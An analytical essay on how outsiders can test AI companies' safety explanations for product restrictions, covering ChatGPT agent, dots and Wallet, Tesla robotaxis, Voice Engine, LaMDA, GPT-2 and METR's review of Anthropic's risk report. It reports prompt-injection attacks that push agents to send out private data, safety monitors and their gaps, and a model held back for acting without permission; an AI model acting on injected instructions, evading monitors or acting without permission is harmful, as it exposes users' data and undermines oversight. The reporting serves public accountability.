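OpenAI's test results support this decision. When a simulated attack tried to make ChatGPT agent fetch private information and send it out, the model resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator with o3. On attacks aimed at information already in the conversation, ChatGPT agent resisted 78% of the time and Operator with o3 80%. These figures cover only the model itself, and OpenAI had other defences around it. For Operator, a separate monitoring program had caught 76 of 77 attempted injections while interrupting only 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. Even so, a company whose agent fails to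 resist a third of attempts to fetch private information has a good reason to keep that information out of its reach.

The memory already worked in ordinary ChatGPT, so OpenAI could very probably have left it on. But OpenAI could not yet make the agent resist manipulation, and the restriction depended on that.

OpenAI wrote of the disabled memory, "We may revisit this in the future." It used the same sentence about limits on the agent's internet access when running code. For watch mode, which it also kept, it added that a change would depend on its other safeguards and on what it learned from how people used the product. OpenAI barely specified what would lead it to lift any of these restrictions, though for watch mode it at least named the kind of evidence it would consider.

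### Dots and a wallet that needs a fingerprint

OpenAI launched its next agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. A dot keeps working between conversations, on its own computer and in the apps its user connects. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements, budgeting and writing software among a dot's tasks, and reports that dots ran on GPT-6 Astra.

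The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was holding back that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the new model acted without asking permission. Recognizing when to stop and ask is one of the most important abilities for an agent that works while its user is asleep. OpenAI launched its most ambitious agent on the older model, which is consistent with its claim that permission was a real worry, but it may also have been too late to change models before the launch.

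OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set for their dots and a separate check before a dot acts. The check is an important change from 2025, when OpenAI mainly relied on the agent itself to recognise a risky action and ask about it.

Some of the old limits were gone by December. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, explains that a dot can sign in with a saved password once its user approves. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval may cover many visits. With the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. Dots also share memories with ChatGPT. Users can turn this sharing off, but they cannot view or delete a dot's individual memories.

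OpenAI disabled memory in 2025 because of prompt injection, and it still warns that its defences reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". It may still hold to that reason, since it never said the risk had to be zero. It may have decided that the defences were now good enough, or that a personal assistant that remembers nothing about its user would not sell. If OpenAI had named an acceptable attack rate in July 2025, outsiders could check which explanation is right.

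On November 13, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for adult Pro subscribers in the United States, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains how it works. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint or a face scan. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own expiry date and security code, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card.

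With Operator, users got a confirmation request only if the model produced one, and 8% of the time it did not. A dot that doesn't request approval for a Wallet purchase gets no token and cannot pay. OpenAI has made the check on spending much stronger without having to make the model more reliable. A tired user can still approve the wrong item with a fingerprint, and the fingerprint check doesn't stop a dot from emailing the wrong person.

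| | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots and Wallet, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | The user takes over | The user logs in when asked | The dot uses a saved password after approval |
| Purchases | The agent should ask first | The agent should ask first, and always did in tests | No payment through Wallet without a fingerprint, face scan or similar check |
| Bank transfers | Refused | Refused | The user must take over |
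| Memory | Not among the announced limits | Switched off | Shared with ChatGPT |
| Being away from the screen | Pauses the task on sensitive sites | Pauses the task on sensitive sites | Dots are built to keep working |

OpenAI intends the fingerprint requirement for every purchase to be temporary. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time. Several months earlier, in June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had reported that Visa and OpenAI wanted agents to pay without a manual checkout each time.

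A spending limit can make delegation safer even if the agent never improves. If an agent buys the wrong thing once in 200 purchases and each purchase is limited to $50, a million purchases would include about 5,000 wrong orders worth at most $250,000 in total, and the buyers could return many of them. Without a limit, a single wrong order could cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI says that delegation will come with "enhanced safeguards", but its statement doesn't specify an error rate at which the fingerprint would become unnecessary. If OpenAI drops the check next year, outsiders will want to know how often users had been rejecting the purchases their dots proposed. That figure would show how often the approval step had stopped unwanted purchases, and OpenAI should be able to collect it.

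Shopping agents also face obstacles other than reliability. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that websites must stop blocking agents by accident and that fraud systems must be updated to recognise their purchases. Some companies block agents deliberately. Constantin reports that Amazon does not let them buy on its site and that United Airlines will stop them booking tickets. Fingerprint approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, which is useful when a customer disputes a charge. OpenAI might therefore keep the fingerprint requirement for a while even if its agents never bought the wrong thing.

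The ban on moving money has lasted longest. Nearly two years after Operator, a user who wants a dot to make a transfer still has to take over and do it personally. The limit has remained while several generations of models, including the one that misread wallet addresses, have been replaced, so misreading can no longer be the whole explanation. A misdirected transfer is still much harder to undo than a purchase, and attackers could still try to cause one with hidden instructions on a web page. Some financial firms also block AI agents, including JPMorgan and the broker Schwab, according to Constantin. Anthropic avoids the problem by making Claude's finance feature read-only.

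### Tesla's robotaxis and the person in the front seat

The same question applies to self-driving cars, where far more is at stake. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025. The service used a small number of Model Y cars, accepted only invited riders, and covered part of the city. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car.

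Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, attributed the pace of the rollout to caution. Shortly before the launch, he wrote on X that the company was being "super paranoid about safety" and that the date might slip. In October he told investors that Tesla was moving carefully because even one accident would make headlines around the world. He expected to remove the monitors from large parts of Austin by the end of the year.

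Much supports this account. A company that cared only about appearances would not have wanted an employee in every car, since the monitor made the service look unfinished and cost money on each trip. When Tesla added highway trips in Austin in September, it moved the monitor into the driver's seat for those trips and called this a self-imposed precaution. A careful company would add protection there because crashes at highway speed are worse. Musk's remark about headlines mixes concern for the public with concern for Tesla's reputation, but both are reasons to avoid crashes as long as crashes attract attention.

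Still, a company might use a monitor out of caution or because its car can't drive reliably without one. The monitor is a precaution if they never have to do anything, but the car depends on them if it would otherwise hit something every few thousand miles. The best evidence would be how often monitors intervened and what would have happened if they had not. Tesla did not publish this for Austin in 2025.

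Musk's forecasts make the explanation harder to accept in full. In July 2025 he said that Tesla's robotaxis could reach half the American population by the end of the year if regulators allowed it. They came nowhere near that, partly because of regulators. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla kept an employee in the driver's seat because it lacked California's permits for driverless service, which it needed however capable the software was. Texas regulated Tesla far less, yet the monitors were still in the Austin cars at the end of December.

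Outsiders can use crash reports to estimate how reliable self-driving cars are. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and publishes the reports. Electrek, a news site that is often critical of Tesla, counted 14 reported crashes from Tesla's Austin service by mid-January 2026. It estimated from Tesla's mileage charts that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to about one crash every 57,000 miles. A safety monitor was in the car for nearly all of those miles.

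The robotaxis may be safer than this figure suggests. The regulator's reports include minor bumps and cases where another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, and human drivers often don't report such incidents. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The crash descriptions would help separate the robotaxi's errors from other people's, but Tesla had the regulator black them out as confidential business information. The law allows this, but it means Tesla withheld the evidence that could best have supported its account.

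An outsider can learn almost nothing from the absence of deaths over 800,000 miles. There are roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.01 deaths over that distance. To be 95% confident that its cars were no deadlier than average, Tesla would need about 240 million miles without a fatality.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a more useful record. By January 2025, its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, with or without passengers, about 70 times Tesla's total a year later. Researchers, most of them at Waymo, compared those miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Waymo has an interest in that result, but it publishes the underlying crash data and leaves the descriptions in its reports to the regulator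 readable. It had also started years earlier and fitted its cars with lidar and radar, while Tesla relied on cameras. Waymo's record shows how much driving it takes to demonstrate that such cars are safe, and Tesla had not yet done that much when it wanted to remove the monitors, though this does not show that Tesla's cars were unsafe.

On January 22, 2026, Musk announced that Tesla had begun giving some rides in Austin without a monitor in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said the company was starting with a few unmonitored cars among the monitored ones. This gradual start is consistent with caution, but Musk's announcement did not include a crash rate, a mileage total or a count of interventions to show that the cars were ready.

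## Compare with rivals and look for evidence the announcement did not control

Comparing a company with its rivals can show outsiders whether a limit is specific to that company, even without confidential figures. When Tesla put an employee in every Austin robotaxi in 2025, Waymo was already carrying passengers with nobody in the front seats. Driving without a monitor was therefore possible, and Tesla's reason for using one was specific to Tesla, whether that was its software, its cameras, its short record or its caution.

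If a rival sells the restricted capability, the restriction probably doesn't reflect an industry-wide technical limit. If nobody sells it, such a limit is more likely, although every company may also fear the same lawsuit. The comparison is weak unless the products are similar in quality, price and number of users. A rival's decision to sell the capability also doesn't show that selling it is safe, since the rival may accept more harm.

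Outsiders can also look for what people at the company told audiences other than the public, such as judges, investors or auditors.

### Voice Engine and the companies already selling cloned voices

On March 29, 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. In its announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI said it chose to "preview but not widely release" the technology because imitating voices carries serious risks, especially in an election year. Fortune (2024) noted that New Hampshire authorities were investigating robocalls that had imitated President Joe Biden's voice just before the state's primary.

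Fortune also noted that several startups already sold voice cloning, so the industry clearly had the capability. One of these startups was ElevenLabs, which had offered cloning since early 2023 and which VentureBeat later named as a competitor to OpenAI in the voice market.

OpenAI's own products are even better evidence that it could too. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the same model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a speech service for developers since that November. The service offered six preset voices, each made from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. Developers had been using cloned voices for months without knowing it. One of them, Willison (2024), had built a tool on the service and wrote in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that he was surprised to learn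 how the voices were made.

The model also needs no extra training for a new speaker, and OpenAI had left out only the step in which customers supply the recording. Generating speech in a customer's own voice should therefore have taken about as much computing power as generating it in a preset one, so a shortage of computers is a poor explanation for the restriction.

TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) describes a draft blog post that OpenAI had not meant to publish. According to the draft, OpenAI had planned to offer the tool to up to 100 trusted developers on March 7, 2024, and had already set prices. It postponed the launch at the last moment and announced the preview three weeks later. The draft is evidence that the product worked and that OpenAI intended to sell it, but it doesn't explain why the company changed its plans.

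OpenAI lacked a way to stop impersonation. It wrote in the March announcement that any broad release of the technology should come with two safeguards: a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people. By early 2024, ElevenLabs had versions of both. It verified speakers for its professional cloning service and had begun to block imitations of candidates in the American and British elections.

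Such safeguards were possible, but the industry's versions were often weak. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in March 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no meaningful technical barrier to cloning someone's voice without permission. Customers of these four often only had to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice. OpenAI may well have wanted stronger safeguards before it opened the tool to everyone.

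OpenAI also had more to lose than ElevenLabs. Meta, another very large company, announced a comparable speech model, Voicebox, in June 2023 and withheld it because of the potential for misuse, while startups sold theirs. A large company reaches more customers, including more fraudsters, and a scandal would do more damage to its other products. Comparing OpenAI with ElevenLabs therefore cannot show whether OpenAI held back out of concern for victims or for its own reputation.

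One could reasonably object that the restriction did little good, because a fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could buy a cloned voice elsewhere for a few dollars. OpenAI would presumably answer that the preview gave people time to prepare, and the company did urge banks to stop using a customer's voice as proof of identity. How much harm the restriction prevented depends on how much better or cheaper Voice Engine was than the tools already on sale, and OpenAI published no comparison.

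BGR remarked that the tool was still unreleased more than a year after the announcement. The first sign of a wider release came on December 22, 2025, when *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a product called Custom Voices. Custom Voices does what Voice Engine did, using newer models that OpenAI says sound more natural and match the original recording more closely. OpenAI still limited it to eligible customers, "to ensure safe use". The table compares the 2024 announcement with OpenAI's guide for developers in autumn 2026.

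| | March 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can clone a voice from a recording | A small group of trusted partners | Eligible customers who apply through the sales team, with at most 20 such voices per organisation |
| Check on the speaker's consent | Partners had to obtain it; OpenAI wanted an automatic check before any broad release | The speaker records a fixed sentence of consent, and the voice must match the sample |
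| No-go list of prominent voices | Wanted before any broad release | Not mentioned |
| Voices that copy nobody in particular | Six presets | Presets, and new voices that any developer can create from a written description |

OpenAI has built the first of its two safeguards and still hasn't opened cloning to everyone. That fits its 2024 announcement, where it said both safeguards were necessary and left open whether it would ever release the tool widely. A company might also send customers to its sales team because it prefers large contracts.

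The last row of the table makes that commercial explanation less likely to be complete. Any developer can have OpenAI generate a new voice from a phrase such as "a calm adult with a mid-range pitch", but needs approval to copy a real person's voice. OpenAI sells both features through the same service and restricts only the one that makes impersonation easy. The capability it lacked in 2024 was detecting misuse. On the public evidence, Voice Engine is one of the clearer safety choices among these cases.

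### LaMDA and the reputation of Google

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. From August 2022, small groups of members of the public could try only three narrow demonstrations of it, in an app called AI Test Kitchen.

Google had published evidence that the model was not ready. In a January 2022 paper on LaMDA, its researchers reported that making the model larger improved its conversation much more than its safety or factual accuracy. Further training helped with both, but LaMDA still fell short of human level. These shortcomings were a capability limit and also a sound reason for caution, because people may act on false information from a company they rely on for facts.

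OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a Google staff meeting two weeks later, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023. On March 21, Google began admitting people in the United States and Britain from a waiting list, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

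ChatGPT showed that a company could build such a chatbot and run it for millions of people, but not that Google's model was as good, since OpenAI had trained its own extensively on human feedback. Character.AI is a closer comparison because its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had led much of the work behind LaMDA at Google. According to The Wall Street Journal, Google executives repeatedly refused to let them release their chatbot, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. They left in 2021 to found Character.AI and opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. That they could release a chatbot so soon after leaving suggests that Google's standards and exposure held LaMDA back more than any lack of knowledge did.

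Google did risk harm to its business by releasing a chatbot that made mistakes. In mid-November 2022, Meta put Galactica, a language model for science, on the web, but withdrew the demonstration after three days because scientists were appalled at how fluently it made things up. In February 2023, Google's advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT constantly made similar mistakes without any comparable effect on OpenAI.

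The comparison also points to the cost of computing, which Dean's answer, as CNBC reported it, leaves out. Google launched Bard on a lightweight version of LaMDA, which it said needed significantly less computing power and so could serve more people. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that month that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google may therefore have had two reasons to keep the full model to itself. But cost alone would not have prevented a small public trial, and Google did not offer one of Bard until after ChatGPT had appeared.

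There is reason to doubt that Bard had become safe enough by March. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tested it before release had called it "a pathological liar", and that one had warned that its advice on scuba diving could lead to serious injury or death. Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible-innovation team, had reportedly overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard unready. Gennai replied that she had passed the reviewers' concerns to senior leaders, who judged a limited experiment with safeguards and warnings acceptable.

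After ChatGPT came out, Google had much more to lose by waiting, while LaMDA's faults were largely the same. Google could sincerely have thought the risk of release too high when no competitor was gaining from its caution, and acceptable once one was. The evidence does not show that Google invented the danger. But anyone who had taken Google's caution as a promise to wait until the model was reliable would have been wrong by February.

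### What people write for other readers

Dean was speaking to Google's staff, many of whom knew how good LaMDA was. A public announcement, by contrast, addresses customers, regulators and competitors at once, and the company controls every word. People often speak more precisely to a narrower audience that knows the subject or can punish them for being misleading. A witness can be prosecuted for perjury, and a company that deceives its investors can face a fraud case.

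The speaker still wants something from that audience. OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's computers was meant to make OpenAI look like the better investment. Employees who talk to reporters may have lost an internal argument. The speaker's motive suggests which way the account is likely to lean, and a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has to describe the serious risks to its business in a prospectus. A shortage of computing power that the company never mentioned in a product announcement may well appear there.

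#### An email from 2016

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, on January 2, 2016, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that this should change as they got closer to building AI.

Sutskever was responding to an essay about the dangers of open research. He summarized its argument that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, a laboratory that published everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that it was "totally OK to not share the science", as long as everyone benefited from the result. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps the medium term "for recruitment purposes",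 and Musk replied, "Yup".

In the email, Sutskever privately gave a safety reason for becoming less open, at a time when OpenAI had no product to protect. He gave a self-interested reason for being open, which was that it helped recruit researchers, who like to work where they can publish. People often cite the email as proof that OpenAI's later talk of safety was a cover for commerce, but that reading is almost backwards. The email does undermine the impression that OpenAI regarded open publication as a lasting principle.

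The 2016 email also doesn't settle why OpenAI withheld any particular thing years later. When the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety in its technical report. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". A reader with only the 2016 email would have guessed that safety mattered more. Companies rarely rank their reasons in public, and Sutskever's ranking is more credible because it made OpenAI look less high-minded.

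OpenAI published the email in March 2024, shortly after Musk sued the company for abandoning its founding mission. It chose messages that helped its defence, as any party to a lawsuit would. Musk had also received the email and had good reason to object if it was inaccurate.

The case went to trial in 2026, and the court record added documents that OpenAI had not selected. In January the court unsealed private notes that Brockman had written in 2017, while the founders argued over whether to create a for-profit company. In one, he worried that declaring their commitment to the nonprofit would have been "a lie" if they changed its form three months later. OpenAI responded that Musk's lawyers had taken such passages out of context, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, provided he controlled it.

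Brockman's notes are about OpenAI's legal structure and don't cover why it held back a model, so they bear only indirectly on product restrictions. They show a founder weighing what the group could truthfully say in public against what it might soon do, which is a reason to look for a second source when OpenAI explains itself. They also show that he cared about the difference. Court exhibits like these can be vivid, which makes it easy to treat them as evidence on questions they don't address.

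### A delay that the government could confirm

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, after a short preview. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026) reported that the preview gave the Trump administration time to review security concerns.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.6 is easier to check than most because it involves a government review. Officials would know whether the review took place, what they asked for and when they finished, and they could contradict OpenAI because they don't work for it. Nobody outside a company can similarly confirm that it felt unready. Officials may still decline to comment, and a reporter's mention of a review is not confirmation from the people who carried it out.

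Confirmation would still not show whether OpenAI would have released the model sooner without the review. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that runs on GPT-5.6, on the day it released the model, and it may have needed those weeks to finish the agent or to prepare enough computers. If officials finished with GPT-5.6 long before July 9, something else was delaying the release. In the case of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic restored the model the day after the government lifted its export controls on June 30, so the controls were very probably the only thing keeping it off the market.

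### What METR learned from Anthropic's private report

Auditors can sometimes compare a company's public account with a fuller one. In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report on the dangers its models might pose. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that in the 186-page document Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also admitted that it had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including an episode in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. These admissions are a reason to take the report seriously, since a company trying only to look good would have left them out. But readers of the public version could not know whether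 Anthropic had left out anything worse.

METR read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

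People who hear that the risk is low may credit Anthropic's precautions, but METR agrees that it is low mainly because of the argument that the models aren't capable enough to cause the harm. That argument will weaken as the models improve, even if Anthropic keeps every precaution in place.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be a good reason to withhold such examples, because describing what a monitor misses helps anyone who wants to evade it. Whatever the reason, outsiders saw the more favourable part of the evidence and learned this only from METR's review.

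Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could therefore check whether Anthropic's public statements matched the report, but not whether the report described its systems accurately. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

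METR later found a subtler difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two wordings. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

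The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best estimate, but "not yet" suggests some distance from a line that the company thought it might already have crossed. A developer's announcement of a restriction can likewise give readers the wrong idea of what mattered, even if every sentence in it is true.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the previous report, from February 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Because METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic, its agreement is more informative.

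Even a willing auditor needs a testable claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR, would prefer that auditors publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view and judge the auditor's work. She accepts that companies will insist on some redactions and that METR's own investigations have not published everything. An announcement that a model "didn't quite meet the bar" is too imprecise in the same way, because an auditor who doesn't know where the bar was can confirm only that someone decided the model had missed it.

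### What the law and the new auditors can reach

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier model developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not misstate whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

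The law's definitions are narrow. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as biological weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI described Voice Engine as a small model and cited impersonation as the danger. Inventing that danger would very probably not have broken this law, although laws against deceiving consumers might apply.

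Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of the law's reach, assuming it meets the definition of a frontier model. If Anthropic had made up the model's ability to attack software as a way to hide a chip shortage, the statement could have been a violation. But if the danger and the shortage were both real and Anthropic had mentioned only the danger, each sentence about the risk would be true. A prosecutor would have to argue that omitting the shortage made the account of how Anthropic managed the risk materially misleading, which looks difficult.

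SB 53 also requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The developer does not have to give a reason for each restriction or say whether cost or competition played a part. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The law protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. An engineer who revealed only that a "safety delay" was caused by a chip shortage would have a weaker claim to that protection, unless the false explanation itself broke the law.

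The auditors hired under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence might see more. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary accord in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors must measure.

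An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a safety team existed when a company said it did, whether the company ran the tests it described, and who approved a release. The auditor could also compare the date of a safety decision with the date of a forecast that the company would have too few computers. Access to such forecasts will depend on the auditor's contract and the coming standards. The commitments Reuters described do not include telling the public about commercial reasons for a restriction.

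Kembery and Reed's proposal for published access policies would come closer. They want a company to set out in advance how it decides who gets which kind of access, in a detailed document for staff, a shorter public one and a memo for governments. Outsiders could then check whether a restriction followed that procedure. Even this would reveal a commercial motive only indirectly, when the company departed from its procedure and could not explain why.

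## Follow the restriction after the obstacle is gone

Outsiders rarely see the forecasts and emails behind a restriction, but they can watch what happens to it. Once the stated obstacle has gone, the developer has to keep the rule, change it or drop it, and its choice is evidence about the original reason. Five outcomes are common:

- The developer keeps the rule. If the obstacle really has gone, the stated reason was incomplete. The developer may have had a second reason from the start or found one later.
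- The developer replaces the rule with a narrower control, as OpenAI did when it let DALL·E 2 users edit faces under better filters, or when it required a fingerprint for an agent's purchases. This suggests that the broad rule made up for a tool the developer lacked.
- The developer lifts the rule and publishes evidence. This supports the original reason best, provided the evidence concerns the original danger. Anthropic's falling attack rates for Claude for Chrome did.
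- The developer lifts the rule with no explanation. It may have solved the problem quietly, exaggerated the danger in the first place, or given in to competition, and outsiders can't tell which.
- The developer hands the rule to users as a setting. This makes sense if the remaining risk falls on the person who changes the setting, as when a dot's owner decides whether it shares memories with ChatGPT. It would be a poor answer to fraud, because a fraudster would simply switch the protection off.

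Lifting a restriction does not by itself show bad faith. A developer that lifts a conditional restriction after fixing the problem has done what it said it would. It may also learn that the danger was smaller than it feared, and it should then lift the restriction even without the safeguard it wanted. Suspicion is more reasonable if the obstacle remains when the restriction is lifted, especially if a competitor has released something similar in the meantime, as happened with Google's LaMDA.

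### GPT-2

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The company worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It therefore published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion.

When OpenAI restricted GPT-2, it didn't know how people would misuse the model and had no reliable way to detect its text. Serving capacity wasn't a reason for the restriction, since people who download a model run it on their own computers.

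OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment. The company admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss it again in six months. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many groups did so at first and give everyone else time to prepare.

OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. It also said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version changed its mind. This exit condition is better than most because OpenAI named what would stop the release, though it didn't say how much misuse would be too much.

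OpenAI released the full model in November with five findings, two of which supported release. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the full model was only slightly more convincing than the version already public. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07.

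Comparing the full model with the previous release makes the final step look small. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the version released in August, but 0.84 higher than the one released in May. A developer that releases models in small enough steps can always say that the next step adds little.

Two other findings pointed the other way. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their cause. GPT-2's writing was also still hard to detect. OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on a test in which half the texts came from GPT-2, and the company said this was not good enough to use alone. If only 1% of posts on a website came from GPT-2 and the detector misjudged 5% of both generated and genuine posts, about five of every six posts it flagged would be genuine. The fifth finding was that researchers needed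 standards for studying bias.

The finding about misuse also had limits, because OpenAI could not reliably observe the governments and sophisticated criminals most capable of misusing the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no sign that they had written code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people knew little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted their interest.

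OpenAI therefore lifted the restriction without a good detector. But by then the restriction was preventing much less. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a 2019 article, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Larger models had been available since August, and OpenAI said it had continued the staged release to give other developers a complete example to learn from. Withholding a model that others can reproduce protects few people and inconveniences researchers, so the release was reasonable.

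Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, which staged the release of its own language model, Grover. He told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some people still recommended staged release. It also reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began a staged release, so the developer does not always decide when a restriction ends.

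The GPT-2 case came up again in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes OpenAI as declaring GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI's announcement does not contain those words, and the company's actual statement was much less certain. The Decoder also saw an important difference, in that Anthropic could point to real flaws its model had found in widely used software.

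In June, after Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that both episodes followed the same routine: "Scare, hype, release." He noted that some of the same people were involved. Three of the seven people credited on OpenAI's original post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic.

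Marcus is right that the warnings brought publicity and that the companies benefited. But a company that sincerely restricted a model until some condition was met would also start with a warning and end with a release, so the sequence is no evidence of a trick. The shared authors don't settle the question either, since people who honestly worried about misuse in 2019 would probably still worry in 2026. Marcus's argument would be stronger if Anthropic had released Mythos without new safeguards.

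### OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 chatbots

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let approved developers build products on it. OpenAI said this would help fund research, spare smaller companies the expense of running a very large model, and let the company cut off anyone who misused it. Developers had to pass a review before launching a product. OpenAI said open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text about anything, were "especially susceptible to misuse". It promised to widen the permitted uses as it gained experience.

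In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an employee told a developer that open-ended chatbots, which will discuss anything, were "a disallowed use case". The written rules quoted in the thread were slightly less strict. They banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots, but only set a very high bar for general friendship bots.

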